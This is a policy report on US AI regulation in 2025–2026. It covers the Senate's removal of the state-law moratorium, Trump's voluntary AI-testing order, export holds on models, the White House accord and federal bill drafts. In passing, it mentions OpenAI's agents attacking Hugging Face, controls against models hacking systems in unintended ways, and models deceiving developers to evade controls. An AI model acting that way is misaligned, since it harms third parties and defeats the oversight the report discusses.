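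Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, examined two bills introduced on 7 December. He thought Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, which the Assembly speaker co-authored, would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place". Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 is more aggressive. It would limit the share of computing power that companies devote to AI research and development, set minimum spending on safety, and delay the use of new models for that research. Mowshowitz thought hardly anyone would have taken such a bill seriously a year earlier, and he attributed the change to events.

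## How did campaigns stop Congress from barring state AI laws?

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Less than six weeks later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision, as hundreds of state officials from both parties had asked. Few appeals to Congress about AI have succeeded so completely. But the people who wrote to Congress wanted it to leave state law alone, which is a much smaller request than asking for federal rules, as many later letters do.

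### A ban inside a budget bill

Adam Thierer, of the conservative-leaning R Street Institute, proposed the moratorium in 2024. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, raised it at a hearing in May 2025, and House Republicans wrote it into the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's package of tax and spending cuts. Section 43201(c), which the Center for American Progress reproduces, would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems, including existing laws. Before the vote, the drafters exempted laws that impose criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

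A budget bill suited supporters of the ban because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to end debate. But the Byrd Rule bars provisions with little bearing on the budget from such bills, so Senate Republicans turned the ban into a condition on federal funding. As Insurance Journal (2025) described it, a state that regulated AI would lose access only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, so California could have kept its laws by giving up its share. Opponents warned, though, that the wording might also let federal officials take back larger broadband grants that states had already won.

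The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and more than 100 state and local business associations argued for the moratorium in a letter of 9 June. They wrote that states and cities had introduced over 1,000 AI bills that year, and that a patchwork of rules would hurt small firms most. Strict states would in effect regulate the others, they added, because companies prefer to sell one product nationwide. They said a moratorium would give Congress time to write national rules. Other supporters, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, argued that state laws would slow American companies in the race with China.

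The number of bills exaggerates the problem, since most bills fail. *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026) cites the National Conference of State Legislatures' count of 1,539 AI bills introduced in 2026, of which 280 were enacted. The point about strict states is sound, but it supports a national rule, which the moratorium did not contain. In *AI Moratorium Stripped from BBB*, Mowshowitz asked why people who wanted to wait and see about AI would not do the same with state laws. Congress could override a state law once that law caused trouble.

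### Who wrote to Congress

The main letters against the ban, including those against a second attempt that autumn, were these:

| Date in 2025 | Senders | Number |
|---|---|---|
| May | Attorneys general of 37 states, the District of Columbia and two territories | 40 |
| 3 June | State legislators from all 50 states | 260 |
| 27 June | Republican governors | 17 |
| 30 June | Child-safety, consumer, civil rights, religious and AI policy groups | More than 130 |
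| 25 November | Attorneys general | 36 |
| November | State legislators | More than 270 |

The state legislators who wrote to Congress in June were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*. The Tennessee Attorney General's Office lists Tennessee among the four states that led the attorneys general. Tennessee's governor, Bill Lee, signed the governors' letter, and one of its U.S. senators, Marsha Blackburn, would soon decide the outcome.

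In that letter, the Republican governors (2025) praised the rest of the bill and supported "American AI dominance". They objected to losing "states' powers to protect our citizens", citing an Arkansas ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people and a Utah rule that companies must disclose when a customer is dealing with AI. They did not mention catastrophic risk, and no state had yet enacted a frontier AI law. NASCIO (2025), the association of state chief information officers, published a similar objection on behalf of states, cities and counties.

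Parents whose children had died after being harmed online also appealed to Congress. One was Megan Garcia, who had sued the maker of a chatbot that she said had pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself.

The 30 June letter shows that part of the coalition behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* existed before the declaration. Its signers included the Future of Life Institute, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, alongside the American Federation of Teachers, the NAACP, the Institute for Family Studies and the Center for Arizona Policy, a Christian conservative group. Several of these organisations were already campaigning together seven months before the New Orleans meeting.

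### How the compromise fell apart

Blackburn had opposed the moratorium from the beginning. On Sunday 29 June she and Cruz agreed to cut it to five years and exempt state laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses (Axios, 2025). The exemption for names, images and likenesses was important to Tennessee, whose ELVIS Act restricts AI imitations of musicians' voices.

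An exempt law could still fail if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The groups that wrote on 30 June pointed out that a law written for AI burdens AI by design, so the ELVIS Act would probably fail. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, thought the test might lead to many lawsuits and a new kind of patchwork, according to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*.

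Nguyen, in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, reconstructed the next 24 hours. At eight on Monday morning, Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and activist, phoned Steve Bannon to say the compromise was worse than the original. They spent the day on Bannon's programme urging viewers to call their senators. Davis later counted 9,000 contacts from 3,000 people. Even if all of them had gone to the 53 Republican senators, each office would have received about 170, enough to notice but not to overwhelm it.

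Davis also pressed Trump's staff to keep the president out of the argument. Cruz said Trump had privately called the deal "a terrific agreement", but Trump never endorsed it in public. At eight that evening Blackburn announced she could not accept the text. An hour later she and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, filed an amendment to remove the whole provision.

Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul gave the 47 Democrats and their allies 50 votes. Susan Collins, a moderate Republican from Maine, gave them a majority when she joined the amendment. The Senate voted after 4 a.m. on Tuesday, 1 July. Cruz voted to strike his own proposal, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

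The 99 to 1 result is therefore weak evidence of how many senators supported state AI laws. Some 48 Republicans, including Cruz, voted with the majority once their votes were no longer needed. Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who had favoured a moratorium, told Privacy Daily that the final text was "simply not workable" (*State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate*). Others may have seen no reason to annoy their governors by defending a moratorium that was already going to fail.

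### The second attempt, through the defence bill

On 18 November 2025 Trump called for "one Federal Standard", according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025), and House Republican leaders tried to add a ban on state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this bill every year, so members often attach unrelated measures to it. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025) reported that 36 attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders a week later to oppose the ban. In another letter, organised by House members, Matsui (2025) and the other signatories cited the Senate's July vote.

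The ban never reached a vote this time. Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, said he would oppose it because the committees responsible for the subject did not agree (Washington Examiner, *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*). In December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, said both sides were "kind of dug in" (Washington Examiner, *Thune casts doubt on AI moratorium pushed by White House*). House Republicans gave up, and Congress passed the defence bill without the ban.

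### The executive order and its record in court

Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025, he signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones. The order also threatened to withhold some federal grants, including broadband money, from states with such laws. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) records criticism from both parties. Florida's Ron DeSantis said that "an executive order can't block states", and Bannon called the order "entirely unenforceable".

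The order cannot displace a state law by itself. According to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, the Commerce Department refers a law to the task force, the Justice Department sues, and a court must then agree to block the law. The attorney general created the task force in January 2026 with a memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026).

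Its first known target was a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI decisions that disfavour people by race, sex or similar traits. This was the only state law that Trump's order had singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI sued on 9 April, and the Justice Department asked to join the case two weeks later. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, because it would require companies to prevent unintended disparities but allow them to discriminate to promote diversity. The department could have made this constitutional argument without the order.

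Colorado agreed not to enforce its AI Act against xAI until the court had ruled on a request to suspend the law, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The state then repealed the law. The lawsuit may have hastened the repeal, but Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) mentions that efforts to amend and delay the law were already under way. In July the federal government was still citing the repealed law in a proposal against state AI rules, Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

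The Justice Department backed xAI again in August, in the company's challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which generate realistic nude images of people from ordinary pictures (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). A federal judge refused to suspend the law on 4 September, and xAI appealed the same day. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge relied mainly on xAI's three-month delay in suing and did not discuss whether the company was likely to win. The decision therefore does not indicate how other state laws would fare in court.

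By December 2026, these two interventions in xAI's lawsuits were the only known court actions under the order, and neither concerned a frontier AI law. In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found no sign that the White House had carried out its threat to withhold money. States had introduced more AI bills than the year before. In November, the Justice Department announced another AI task force to coordinate its enforcement against AI misuse (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

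### Why blocking a law is easier than passing one

A bill has to get through committees, both chambers and the president, and its opponents can stop it at any of these points. By custom, negotiators add an outside measure to the defence bill only if the leaders of both parties on the relevant committees in both chambers accept it. Rogers called these leaders the "four corners", and a refusal by any one of them can be enough to keep a measure out.

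Opponents of the budget provision had a harder task, because the House had already passed it and they needed a Senate majority to remove it. But they could threaten the whole bill, which had passed the House by one vote. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia admitted that she had voted for the bill without knowing that the moratorium was in its 940 pages. She promised to vote against it if the moratorium was still there when it came back to the House.

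People can also agree to block something without agreeing on what should replace it. Hawley told Fox News that Congress should start by banning chatbots for minors. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, who had also fought the moratorium, thought the country would be better off if Congress "passed a lot fewer laws". Cantwell wanted a national framework that protected consumers. All three could vote against the moratorium, but Johnson would probably oppose a federal safety law, and the other two might disagree over its contents.

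### Letters, state powers or a few senators?

Most of the letters had arrived before Monday 30 June, but the five-year version still seemed to have the votes that morning. The letters may have helped push Cruz into a compromise. They also made it politically safer for Republicans to oppose a provision their leaders supported, since a senator could cite 17 Republican governors. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who led those governors, called the vote "a monumental win for Republican Governors" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). The National Conference of State Legislatures thanked the Senate for heeding its call.

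Blackburn's change of mind explains the timing better than the letters do. Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) named her support for Tennessee's AI laws and her long campaign for children's online safety as her main motives. Bannon and Davis credited their own pressure, and Republican staff, lobbyists and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute also credited it. Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her. The calls, the groups' letter and objections from Democrats reached her within about a day, so nobody outside her office can separate their effects.

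Thierer, who had wanted the moratorium to pass, gave a broader reason for its defeat. He told the Associated Press, in an article Broadband Breakfast republished as *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025), that many Republicans' hostility to Big Tech was "the differentiating factor". This hostility would help explain why Bannon's audience cared about an obscure clause in a tax bill, and why a letter from more than 100 business groups did so little to help the moratorium's supporters.

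The ban also failed in the defence bill, even though Trump openly demanded it in November, Blackburn had no deal to abandon, and there was no all-night session. Neither her bargaining nor Trump's earlier silence can therefore fully explain both defeats. Both times, states defended their powers and Congress had no agreed national standard to offer in return. The Washington Examiner reported both as reasons for senators' resistance in the autumn. These two reasons probably mattered most, and the letters were how states made their opposition known. The comparison is imperfect because the July vote itself made a second attempt harder.

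The campaigners' most effective allies were state officials protecting their own authority. That is awkward for campaigners who want a federal law, because a governor who fought for the right to regulate AI may have little interest in giving that power to the federal government.

### Room for the states and no federal rule

The House version would have stopped California, New York and Illinois from enforcing the frontier laws they have since passed. Under the Senate version, they could have enforced those laws but would have lost some federal money. The measure's defeat left state legislators free to proceed without either threat, but it placed no duty on any developer.

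Blocking the ban on state AI laws also made some federal legislation harder to pass. A lobbyist told Axios that Blackburn's break with Cruz had "frozen whatever momentum was left" behind the Kids Online Safety Act, one of the bills she most wanted. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican legislator from Texas, told Privacy Daily that everyone now realised a federal AI law would be close to impossible. Supporters of preemption later offered more in exchange for it. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 combined federal duties on catastrophic risk with a three-year bar on state laws about model development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

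## What did the call for mandatory testing win from the White House?

In May 2026, Steve Bannon was one of more than 60 allies of President Trump who asked for a rule that would keep dangerous AI models off the market until the federal government had tested and approved them. He had helped stop Congress from blocking state AI laws in 2025, which was an easier goal. Humans First sent their letter to Trump on Friday 15 May, and Axios reported it the following Monday. By December, Trump had called off the signing of an order on AI testing, signed a nearly identical one twelve days later, and obtained a safety accord from six companies. None of these measures requires developers to submit models for testing.

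### An "America First" case for government approval

The signers wanted Trump to impose the rule by executive order, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. But that spring Ball and Frazier had argued that the administration had no authority to make vetting compulsory, so a developer could have challenged such an order in court with a fair chance of winning.

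About three dozen of the signers were church leaders. Besides Bannon and Amy Kremer, The Decoder named Ryan Girdusky of the 1776 Project PAC, a conservative political committee, and Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico. None of the signers it named is an AI researcher. Trump had reason to notice the letter because of who signed it, not for technical advice.

The White House's main argument against regulation was that it would slow America down in its race with China. The signers agreed that America should lead in AI and used the president's own slogan to make their case, writing that America First means "the protection of our people first". They complained of "unelected elites" experimenting on the public, and warned that some companies had talked about selling their most capable systems to countries with different values. They also flattered Trump by writing that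 mandatory testing was the sort of "strong, principled, and pragmatic leadership" he had already shown.

"We know that we cannot trust these companies to police themselves," they wrote, in a passage the Washington Examiner quoted.

### Was the May draft mandatory?

The White House was already working on an order when the letter arrived. Accounts conflict on whether the order would have required developers to undergo a 90-day government review or made that review voluntary.

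Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the leaked draft in full, and it makes government review of AI models voluntary. Developers "would be able to" give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before other trusted partners received it. A separate clause says the section does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The copy is dated only "May XX", so officials could have changed it before the planned signing. They are unlikely to have made the review compulsory, though, because critics were complaining that a voluntary review might one day become compulsory.

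The mandatory version probably came earlier. Mitchell (2026) reported on 20 May, in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*, that officials had considered requiring early access to new models. Some had wanted to make review a condition of government contracts. By the time Mitchell wrote, only a voluntary plan was left.

Under the draft, the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs much of the government's electronic intelligence and cyber defence, would lead secret tests of how capable AI models are at cyberattacks. Its director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could ask whether its model qualified, let officials examine it, and help them choose banks, utilities or other partners to receive it early. Those partners could then fix weaknesses in their software before criminals had the same model.

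The draft gave officials no instructions for handling a model that turned out to be dangerous. Mitchell's sources said the White House was putting that question off. It was the main question for the signers of the Humans First letter, since requiring approval for a model means little unless someone can refuse it.

### The signing that Trump called off

On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying in. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. A few days later, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) summarized what was known in *AI Governance by Phone Call*.

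David Sacks had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in late March but could still reach the president by phone. One official said that Sacks called "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed it". Reports differ on whether they spoke on Wednesday night or Thursday morning, but agree that Sacks passed on the industry's fear that a voluntary review would turn into a licensing requirement, slow American companies and help China.

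The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, also made last-minute calls that persuaded Trump not to sign. According to The Jakarta Post (2026), Musk called this false and said the president spoke to him only after declining to sign. Meta also said that Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only afterwards. Semafor's sources, however, described a push by Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks that succeeded because they had sympathisers in the National Economic Council and the vice president's office. The Washington Post and Semafor both relied on unnamed sources, while Musk and Meta have a stake in the matter. Sacks's call is well supported, but what part Musk and Zuckerberg played is unresolved.

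Trump may not have needed much persuading. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source who said that the president "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". "Doomers" is a dismissive word for people who expect AI to end in disaster. Politico gave a more ordinary explanation, which Gizmodo repeated, that several chief executives could not come and would have sent deputies, which would have spoiled the photograph.

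Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favoured voluntary vetting, so the industry was not united against the order. The signers of the Humans First letter were therefore asking for much more than two leading developers would accept, while the president was refusing even voluntary vetting.

### Thirty days, if the developer agrees

Trump signed the order on 2 June, without a ceremony. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, described the cancelled version as broader. But the only substantive difference between the leaked draft and the signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is that the maximum review period fell from 90 days to 30. The other edits are small, such as giving the commerce secretary a formal role, and the clause against licensing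 is identical.

The shorter period makes it easier for developers to take part. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft, had conceded that 90 days was a real drawback in a fast race, and had wondered whether the government's testers could keep up. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, had noted that developers released six models in one recent three-month period. But 30 days also gives the testers less time to find what they are looking for.

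The White House played down the order. "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models," it wrote on social media, adding that doing so would chill free speech and innovation (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*).

*Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls Trump's order the federal government's most far-reaching move into the AI market so far, because officials would see the models themselves. It also notes that the order requires no testing and gives the government no power to stop a release. President Biden's order was more binding, since it required companies to notify the government before training the largest models and to share their safety test results. Trump's order lets officials examine more than Biden's did, but only if companies agree.

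Critics disagreed about whether the order would do too little or give the government too much power. Senator Bernie Sanders said it did "almost nothing to protect Americans", Lennett reported. Adam Thierer, who had proposed the moratorium on state AI laws, thought the process was voluntary in name only and that officials would use it to gain control over much more than security. Juan Londoño, of the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the order on the whole, but told O'Brien that the NSA director's wide discretion could let the government punish companies it was quarrelling with. Anthropic, for example, was in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract.

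Thierer has a point about the long run. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, stressed how much the order sets up, including the classified tests and the review window. Liu's history of the federal cybersecurity framework shows that voluntary standards can become compulsory for those who depend on the government. Sacks objected to the order because of that possibility, and a supporter of mandatory testing might welcome it for the same reason.

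As it stands, the order is weaker than what the letter asked for and covers fewer risks. The signers worried about bioweapons, elections, financial systems and the military. The NSA's tests measure only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but had mediocre hacking ability would not qualify for review.

### Models held back by other means

The government did keep powerful models from the public that summer, but by other means. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that export controls had made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks. OpenAI had to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials assessed its capabilities.

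Export controls are binding law, with duties, officials who enforce them and penalties for violations. So for a few weeks the administration came closer to the letter's demand than it did with any measure it announced as AI policy. But Fortune found few rules and little transparency in how the administration chose which models to hold back. Unlike a developer seeking approval for an aircraft, the AI companies apparently did not know beforehand what they had to prove.

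Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned of this in May. They wrote that if the order died and no process was settled, the government would still get involved with frontier models, but through back channels and on terms that changed from case to case. They quoted Dean Ball's description of such an arrangement as "opaque and essentially lawless". Trump signed the order, but much of what they feared happened anyway, because agencies had until August to design the voluntary process.

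### A framework that few people had seen

The agencies met their deadline of 1 August, but the White House showed the result only to selected technology companies. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that smaller developers and those that publish their models' weights were generally left out.

The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had by then given outsiders a stronger reason to ask what the government was doing. On 30 July, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Leaders Letter on OpenAI Hugging Face Incident* (2026) urged the administration to investigate with the help of independent auditors. Its signers called the incident as clear a warning shot as anyone could ask for and complained that the government had still not published a clear process for evaluating advanced models. OpenAI itself had reported the incident, which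 the signers took as a sign of how little officials could see on their own.

In early September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework. On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking him to release it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter. The signatories included Public Citizen, Common Cause and the Center for American Progress on the left, and Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the free-market right. The Alliance for Secure AI, whose Brendan Steinhauser had signed in May, also signed the letter, but Humans First did not.

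These groups could agree that the government should not run a secret review, though they could not have agreed on mandatory testing. R Street employs Thierer, and Americans for Prosperity exists largely to campaign against regulation. The consumer groups wanted to know whether the review was strict enough, while the free-market groups had reason to fear that it was too strict. Both could also object that sharing the process only with the largest companies might entrench those companies.

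The signers wrote that the framework held "the power to deny or restrict access for the general public". Such a power seems to contradict the June order, which bars any licence. But the export restrictions of June and July gave the signers reason to worry, and nobody outside a small circle could prove them wrong. They also told Trump that Congress needed to see the framework before it could put protections into law.

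### The accord and its deadlines

On 29 September Trump met the heads of the largest AI companies and published a one-page document he called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Despite its name, the accord is not about machines that outperform people at nearly everything. The signers were Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg, Musk, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

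Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the four layers of control that each company promised:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
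3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

The voluntary agreement is closer in subject to the Humans First letter than the June order was, because it includes biological threats. It also covers training, which comes before the point at which the letter's signers wanted models tested. But no government official examines the models or can refuse one. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) observed that the text states no consequences for a company that ignores it.

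More than 60 of Trump's allies told him that AI companies could not be trusted to police themselves. Four months later, he said top tech firms had signed an accord to do so, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). He was pleased with what he called "tremendous self-policing" and told reporters, "They understand that they have to self-police."

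The accord's text leaves open the possibility of legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks announced on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Even if Congress codified the four steps, it would be requiring audits of controls that the companies had designed, which is roughly what Illinois has already enacted and well short of government approval.

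The accord set no dates, but Stan reported that the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, on 3 December and agreed to deadlines of 31 December and 31 January for teams, auditors and standards. According to a White House statement carried in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies also said they would "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance.

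Oddly, each company has to hire its auditor a month before it has to finish the minimum standards the auditor will test it against. The White House calls these standards "internal", which suggests that each company will write its own.

| Measure in 2026 | Legal duty on the developer | Who checks | Consequence of a breach | Compared with the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans First demand, May | Submit dangerous models for testing | Government | No release | |
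| Unsigned draft, May | None | NSA and other agencies, if the developer agrees | None | Government testing for up to 90 days, cyber only, no approval |
| Executive order, 2 June | None | As in the draft | None | As in the draft, but up to 30 days |
| Export restrictions, June and July | Comply with export law | Federal officials | Penalties under export law | Power to hold models back, few published rules |
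| Framework, August | None, if it follows the June order | Unclear without the text | Unclear without the text | No approval, if it follows the June order |
| Accord, 29 September | None | Company teams, an auditor the company hires, a board committee | None stated | Wider range of dangers, no government testing or approval |
| Deadlines, 3 December | None | As in the accord | None stated | Dates for hiring auditors, none for their findings |

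### Why the White House moved at all

The administration had come into office attacking Biden's safety rules, so a voluntary review and an agreement on audits were a change of direction, though neither was binding. Three plausible explanations account for different parts of what happened.

New models' cyberattack abilities best explain the timing. Anthropic announced Mythos in April. Soon afterwards, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model's apparent ability to find flaws in the world's software. The White House began discussing an order with the industry. Mitchell reported that the Commerce Department's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. All of this happened before Humans First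 wrote to Trump. Mitchell's sources said officials were also worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks before the November elections.

The texts of the June order and the accord also suggest that the letter did not shape them. If it had shaped the order, the order would probably address some of the letter's other concerns, such as bioweapons and financial markets, but it is almost entirely about hacking. The accord came two months after the attack on Hugging Face, and its promise that models will not break into systems in unintended ways reads like a response to the summer's incidents.

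Advice from officials and industry better explains the form these measures took. Bessent reportedly led a group that took the risks seriously and wanted the order signed. The review resembles the short period for "kicking the tires" that Ball and Frazier had proposed, and OpenAI and Anthropic preferred it to be voluntary. Sacks then delayed the order, and it came back with a shorter review. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) went further and recommended considering reviews of models' ability to copy themselves, automate AI research or manipulate people, but the order includes none of these.

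The evidence for pressure from Trump's supporters is weaker. Officials had already backed away from government approval when Axios reported the letter, so the signers' main demand had probably failed before most of Washington heard of it. When Mitchell and O'Brien described the administration's motives in June, they gave Mythos a prominent place and did not mention the letter. Within the week, opponents also used the word "doomers" without harming their case, even though the support of Bannon and three dozen church leaders should have made it harder to dismiss testing as something only doomers wanted.

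Broader public opinion is a more plausible influence, especially in the autumn. Mitchell cited a YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies in which 82 per cent of voters favoured requiring early government access to new models. The institute is an interested party, since its own Michael Toscano signed the Humans First letter, but Gold also wrote that polls were moving towards AI safety rules and against new data centres. Trump held the September meeting five weeks before the midterm elections, and Rugaber and colleagues wrote that it was meant to address Americans' fears about AI. An accord that the companies would sign at once gave him something to show voters without fighting the industry.

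Daniel Schiff, who studies AI policy at Purdue University, doubted in May that the letter would have much effect by itself. He thought the coalition behind it mattered more, because it had money, could talk to church groups and could support candidates. That kind of influence would take longer than seven months to appear.

The letter most plausibly had an effect in the twelve days between the cancelled ceremony and the signing. Trump returned to an order he had just rejected, and the cut from 90 days to 30 may not have been enough on its own to change his mind. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought in late May that falling poll numbers might tempt him to try "AI populism". Bessent's side could have used the letter to argue that the president's own supporters would welcome his signature. If they did, the signers helped get an order signed that expressly ruled out what they had asked for.

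## Has Congress answered the call for binding federal standards?

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on the safety of frontier models. But members of both parties had drafted several, and the latest drafts came much closer than the first to what campaigners wanted.

Campaigners were most precise about this in the letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other organisations sent on 16 September to John Thune and Chuck Schumer, the Republican and Democratic leaders in the Senate, and to all the other senators. Five individuals also signed, including Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. They made three demands:

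1. The government, and not the companies, sets mandatory and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI.
2. Independent evaluators examine advanced models and the way companies develop them, and the law makes these audits compulsory.
3. Federal law sets a floor, and states remain free to require more.

The signers called this the minimum they would expect. Some of them want stronger measures. The Future of Life Institute wants a ban on developing superintelligence, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose head, Malo Bourgon, also signed, wants governments to halt such work worldwide. The signers did not ask for a ban or pre-release approval in the letter.

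Reuters had reported five days before the letter that senators were drafting an AI safety bill, and the signers wrote to influence its contents. Their success is easier to judge than that of most open letters because anyone can compare each draft with the three demands.

### Federal duties in exchange for state powers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. Two more members from each party joined them. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from models they used only internally. Violations would have cost up to $1 million a day. The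 269-page text also dealt with AI's effects on workers.

Much of this resembled the laws of California and New York. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, points out some differences. A "critical safety incident" under the draft did not have to involve actual harm, so companies would have had to report some near misses. But the definition left out cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, which the state laws include.

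In return, states would have been barred for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still have regulated how people use them. Trahan's office wrote that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call noted that the draft did not distinguish federalizing state laws from preempting them. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal rules.

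Several groups that later signed the September letter objected immediately. Americans for Responsible Innovation was already running ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Its president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the attention to catastrophic risk but thought the draft did too little to justify overriding the states. Public Citizen told Gizmodo that the draft was a "disastrous proposal".

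In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety that anyone had proposed, but thought its preemption was broad enough to make it harmful overall. Campaigners now had to decide how much state power to give up for a real federal rule, a harder choice than they had faced in 2025, when the Senate struck out a moratorium that offered no federal duties in exchange.

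### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte introduced a shorter bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it had five original cosponsors, including Trahan. The bill is known as the FRONTIER Act, and its duties increase with the developer's size, as the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains:

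- A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations publishes a report on each new model and reports critical safety incidents.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years also publishes and follows a safety framework. An independent auditor checks its compliance every year.
- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending also hires an independent verification organisation, which the government licenses. The verifier can see unredacted records at any time.

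Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day, so one lasting a month could cost $30 million, whereas California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation.

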